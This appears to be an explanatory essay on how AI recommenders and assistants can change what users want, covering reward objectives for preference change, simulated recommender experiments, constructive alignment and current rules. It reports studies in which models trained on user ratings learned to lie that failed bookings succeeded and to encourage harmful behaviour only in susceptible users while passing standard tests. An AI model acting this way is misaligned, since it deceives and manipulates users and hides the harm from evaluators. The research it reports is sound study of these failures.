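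The most reliable solution is to randomise. If, on a small share of problems, the assistant decides by coin toss whether to promote full solutions, it will fill all four cells with little harm to students. When a developer can't randomise, a system update may help, because similar students get different treatment before and after it. This works only if nothing else that matters, such as an exam, changes at the same time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work by Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner on estimating these effects without randomisation.

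The developer also has to choose what to compare the system with. Turning off promotion measures the effect of promotion, while removing the assistant measures the effect of the whole product. Students without the assistant may still copy from friends or use another chatbot, so removing it doesn't show how they would behave without any outside influence.

Lasting effects make randomisation harder. If seeing a full solution on Monday changes what a student wants on Tuesday, randomising each problem separately will mix the effects of both days. To measure slow changes, the developer has to keep each student on one randomly assigned version for months, then continue measuring after all students return to the same version. Even then, students in different groups may talk to each other, which can affect the comparison.

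Estimating the assistant's influence on one particular student is even harder. If she works on 40 problems, half of them with promotion, the estimated effect of promotion on her has a standard error of about 15 points, nearly as large as the effect. Partial pooling helps, but the assistant can usually estimate how strongly it influences students in general long before it can identify which students it influences most.

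## Choosing an objective when the agent can change what people want

A developer who could predict exactly how the assistant would change a student would still have to decide whether it should serve her earlier or her later preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues illustrate this choice with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) in which a recommender can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The table shows how much Bob values each action in each state.

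| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

If the agent always shows him conspiracy theories, Bob loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later one. Over $H$ steps the total is

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Doing nothing gives $10H$ over $H$ steps. This is better than converting Bob over two steps (20 to 0), but converting Bob is better over three (100 to 30), and its advantage grows with each further step.

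An objective has an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the agent did nothing. The definition includes changes that the agent causes only as a side effect.

### Whose judgement counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement they use. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the value of step $t$ to someone in cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing. The last column shows what the agent does if Bob starts in his natural state and there are at least three steps.

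| Objective | What the agent maximises | Treatment of Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\mathbb{E}\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Converts him |
| Final reward | $\mathbb{E}\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | Converts him |
| Initial reward | $\mathbb{E}\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Leaves him alone |
| Natural-shifts reward | $\mathbb{E}\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_0)\, R_\theta(t)$ | Leaves him alone |
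| Privileged reward | $\mathbb{E}\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for a chosen $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ |
| Myopic reward | $\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(t)\right]$, one step at a time | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies under which preferences develop as they would under $\pi_0$ | Leaves him alone |
| ParetoUD | No single total: improvement by every reachable $\theta$ | Leaves him alone |

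**Present preferences.** Real-time reward values each step by the preferences the person has at that step. Recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement come close to this, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

The study assistant could have the same incentive. Suppose type B students valued a full solution at 12 instead of 10, and each full solution still had a 10% chance of turning a type A student into type B. If the assistant gives a type A student only full solutions, about the first ten will be worth 0 to her, and each one after she changes will be worth 12. Over 100 problems, the expected total is about 1,080, compared with 1,000 from hints.

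Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that adding up the rewards assumes a point for natural Bob is worth the same as a point for influenced Bob, and that nobody knows how to establish this. A defender of real-time reward could claim that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist if the numbers are right, but that claim depends on the same assumption. Natural Bob can't solve the problem by exaggerating either. If he changed his −100 to −10,000 to block the conversion, influenced Bob could raise his 100 in response, and so on without end.

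**Final preferences.** This objective evaluates the whole interaction by the preferences the person has at the end, because people often judge better in hindsight. But once Bob has been influenced, he approves of what the agent did to him, so the agent influences him even if it has only one step. The usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

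**Initial preferences.** An agent that serves only the person's original preferences may act to keep them in place. It leaves natural Bob alone, but if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the agent will keep him one, and if he happens to recover, it will convert him again. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the agent on Bob's latest preferences may not help, because by then he will ask to stay as he is. The personal assistants in the model of Tomašev and colleagues have a milder version of this effect.

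Serving the initial preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An agent that serves this ambition persuades him to become a poet. He then hates the life, which is worth −10 to him at every step, but the agent keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to.

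**Natural or privileged preferences.** The natural-shifts objective uses the preferences the person would have had at each step without the agent. This lets people change, but the agent still pushes Derek into poetry. He would never have become a poet on his own, so he would have kept his old ambition.

A designer could instead treat one set of preferences as correct, such as those the person would have if they knew more and thought faster. These preferences can't be observed, so someone has to decide what they are. If the designer chose Derek's ambition, the result would be the same.

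The no-influence objective allows only policies under which the person's preferences develop as they would have without the agent. In most of the paper's examples, the only such policy is to do nothing. The study assistant can do more. If students don't change on their own, it can give hints to type A students and full solutions to type B students, since this help changes neither type, but it can never help a type B student learn to like hints.

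**Every reachable preference.** ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, allows influence if every version of the person would accept the results. A policy $\pi$ qualifies if

$$\text{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \text{EU}_\theta(\pi_0) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where $\text{EU}_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by $\theta$. The agent then picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy beats, meaning that none is better for one $\theta$ and at least as good for all the others.

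For Bob, only doing nothing passes ParetoUD. For the study assistant, ParetoUD excludes very few policies. If giving no help is worth 1 to both types, the assistant can give partial solutions every time. It can also replace up to six in seven of them with hints, or up to six in seven with full solutions. Hints and full solutions push students in opposite directions, but ParetoUD permits both without ranking them.

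ParetoUD can also allow influence that makes someone miserable. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. The agent can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD allows this because no version of him would rather he drank one. But the fear makes him anxious, and his own rating of each day, made at the time, falls from −1 to −5.

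### Two cases with the same numbers

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. Once she has exercised, she feels energised and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give this case the same rewards and transitions as Bob's.

Many people would say that the trainer may nudge Diana but the recommender should not convert Bob. No objective that uses only the rewards and transitions can allow the first and rule out the second. A designer could add to the model whatever distinguishes the two cases, but would first have to identify it and then measure it for every kind of influence the agent might have. It also isn't obvious that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

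### Shorter and longer horizons

An agent's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up rewards. The myopic objective has a horizon of one step. It protects natural Bob because the first conspiracy theory reduces the agent's reward by 100 and the agent ignores the later gains. A short horizon also prevents an agent from learning, during training, any influence that takes many steps, including slow teaching as well as slow manipulation.

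Over a long horizon, a small gain per step can outweigh a large initial loss. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove this for real-time reward when a person has two possible reward functions and the change between them is permanent. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough.

A short horizon can create other incentives to influence people, because the agent ignores harm that comes later. For example, clickbait attracts a reader more than ordinary news at first, but then she stops trusting the recommendations and enjoys them less. A recommender that optimizes only for the next step will choose clickbait. With a long enough horizon, it will show her news until the last step and then switch to clickbait, because her loss of trust can no longer reduce its reward. YouTube explored longer horizons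 partly to avoid clickbait.

### Preference shifts in simulated recommenders

These examples show which policies an objective favours, but not whether training would find them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users with certain other tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt tastes they expected the recommendations to satisfy.

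A recommender trained to maximise engagement over many steps drove users far from their original tastes and concentrated them in one region of the circle. A recommender that looked only one step ahead did the same to a lesser degree.

The researchers then changed the objective to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{r}_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat{r}_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat{r}_t(u_t^{\text{natural}})\right]$$

Here $\hat{r}_t(u)$ is the value of the user's chosen item under preferences $u$. The objective uses the user's current preferences $u_t$, their initial preferences $u_0$, and the preferences $u_t^{\text{natural}}$ they would have developed with random recommendations. The researchers gave all three equal weight. A recommender now loses reward if it changes people so much that they choose items they would dislike under their initial or natural preferences.

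| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Many steps ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, which is more than the "slight expense" the paper describes.

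A real developer could not observe users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. They then used the network in place of the simulated users to train and evaluate recommenders. The penalty still worked, and the network ranked the recommenders correctly. However, it greatly understated the harm done by the unpenalised recommender, giving it a total of 7.17 on the three measures when the true total was 3.36.

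Carroll, Dragan and colleagues designed the simulation to reward changing people. Their result shows that training can find an incentive to influence people where one exists, but not that any real platform has one. The penalty also has some of the problems of the objectives it combines. On its own, the term for initial preferences would encourage a system to actively keep people's preferences fixed, which the researchers say they would not want.

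### Language models trained on user feedback

Training can also lead a model to influence users harmfully in conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a version of Llama 3 on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. The original model had safety training and behaved well in almost all test settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

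In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and gave good ratings when the model encouraged them, so it learned to do that.

Most real users would probably not reward such advice. In a further experiment, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users in the second setting susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy were no different from the original model's. The descriptions included hints that susceptible users were gullible, but the model also learned to target them without those hints.

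Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel.

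The models were trained to look only one or two messages ahead, so a short horizon did not prevent manipulation. The users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulated ratings don't represent users in general. But their argument only requires that a small minority of users reward harmful answers. That is plausible, since real people rated a flattering chatbot more highly in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, but all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

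### How individual models make influence easier

A calculation shows why the model in the 2% experiment learned to treat people differently. Suppose a manipulative answer raises the rating by 1 point from a susceptible user and lowers it by 1 point from anyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone this answer changes the average rating by $0.02 - 0.98 = -0.96$ points, so a model that can't tell users apart gets higher ratings by avoiding it. But if the model can tell them apart, it can raise its average rating by giving the answer only to users who are more than 50% likely to be susceptible.

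The information that lets a study assistant give each student the right kind of help could also reveal which students are easiest to influence. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. Williams and colleagues also expect the targeting of easily influenced users to become a bigger problem if each user has a separate model.

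This doesn't make population-level models safe, because some weaknesses are common to nearly everyone, such as being unable to see whether a booking went through. But a developer who personalises a system has to test how it treats different kinds of people, because harm to a small group may not show up in an average.

### What people want to want

To decide whether a change in someone's preferences is legitimate, an agent could consider what that person thinks of it. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of preference that a list of likes and dislikes leaves out. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, and preference-change preferences are about how one comes to have them.

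For example, a student may want the full solution tonight and also wish that she enjoyed working things out. She may be happy for the assistant to persuade her with reasons, but not for it to make full solutions slow to load until she gives up asking, even though both methods could leave her with the same preferences.

Franklin and colleagues discuss the view that subliminal influence is wrong because people can't understand why they have the resulting preference, and another view that influence is manipulative if it bypasses a person's capacity for reflective choice. Either view might explain why converting Bob seems worse than nudging Diana, if the recommender influences Bob without his noticing. An ordinary DR-MDP can't express this difference directly, because its reward functions evaluate what happens in the world but not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll, Foote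 and colleagues suggest extending it to evaluate those changes too.

Meta-preferences don't settle every conflict between preferences. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They also argue that calm reflection doesn't always reveal what someone truly wants, since some people feel their real preferences emerge in emotional moments. Meta-preferences can also change, and an agent might influence them.

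### Influence that people ask for

Teachers and therapists are supposed to change people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that institutions openly try to change what people want in moral education, public health and addiction treatment. In their earlier research, some students' educational preferences rested on mistaken beliefs, and correcting those beliefs changed the preferences.

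The study assistant would not teach in this way if it maximised real-time reward. A type B student values a full solution at 10 and a hint at 0. Each hint has a 5% chance of turning her into type A, so the change takes 20 hints on average. Afterwards each hint is worth 10 to her, as each full solution was before, so the assistant would give up about 200 points and gain nothing. A teacher might give her hints anyway, because a teacher also cares about what she will be able to do, which the reward table does not include.

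This argument could excuse a lot of manipulation, since almost anyone who wants to change a person can claim to be helping. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A good justification for influence therefore needs evidence that people benefit and, ideally, their agreement in advance.

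### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for AI systems. People's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values can conflict. Asking people about their preferences can also help create them. For example, people like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although both give the same information. An agent judged only by whether it satisfies preferences could succeed by making people want things that are easy to provide.

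Their alternative, constructive alignment, tries to improve people's wellbeing while limiting how the system may change them. They propose five constraints:

| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system keeps conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values below a limit. |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, the person has little regret about what happened. |
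| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to how they would have developed under a baseline policy. |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences do not grow, on average. |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open. |

For bounded influence, the gap at time $t$ between policy $\pi$ and the baseline $\pi_0$ is

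$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. One limit applies to the gap at each moment and another to the sum of the gaps over time. The baseline need not be doing nothing. In education it could be a human tutor.

Suppose the baseline is a tutor who gives only hints, so a type A student stays type A. After $n$ full solutions from the assistant, she has a $1 - 0.9^n$ chance of being type B, and this chance is the gap. If the gap may never exceed 0.5, the assistant could give six full solutions in a row but not seven. The same limit would allow more if the baseline tutor often gave full solutions.

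Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. Their own proposal is more permissive, but they have not tested it in experiments, and it leaves open the hardest choices, which are the limits, the baseline and the measure of distance. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since influenced Bob would have no regrets. The other constraints would have to protect him. Kanwal and Tran accept that limiting influence can be a mistake when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They also say the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence, so a tool that someone uses once may need none of them.

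### Current rules on manipulation and human agency

Laws can prohibit the clearest abuses without defining a perfect objective. The European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation. The 2021 draft, which Franklin and colleagues quote, banned subliminal techniques that "materially distort a person's behavior" in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. That wording is much narrower than the definition of an influence incentive. It would be hard to apply to a recommender that openly showed Bob conspiracy theories until he liked them, because the method isn't subliminal and Bob may not seem harmed.

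Developers also set their own rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. The new version includes human agency as one of five values and adds a default on supporting it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

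This value concerns what people are able to do, so a model can follow it without first deciding whether a person's earlier or later preferences count. A model following it could give hints rather than full solutions to a student who wants to learn. But the new Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent, and a student may only intend to finish her homework. The Spec also explains how models should use conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. Such information can help a model serve that person better, but a badly trained model could also use it to target them.

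凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully meet the new Model Spec and it is exploring new training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several principles already support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when principles conflict.
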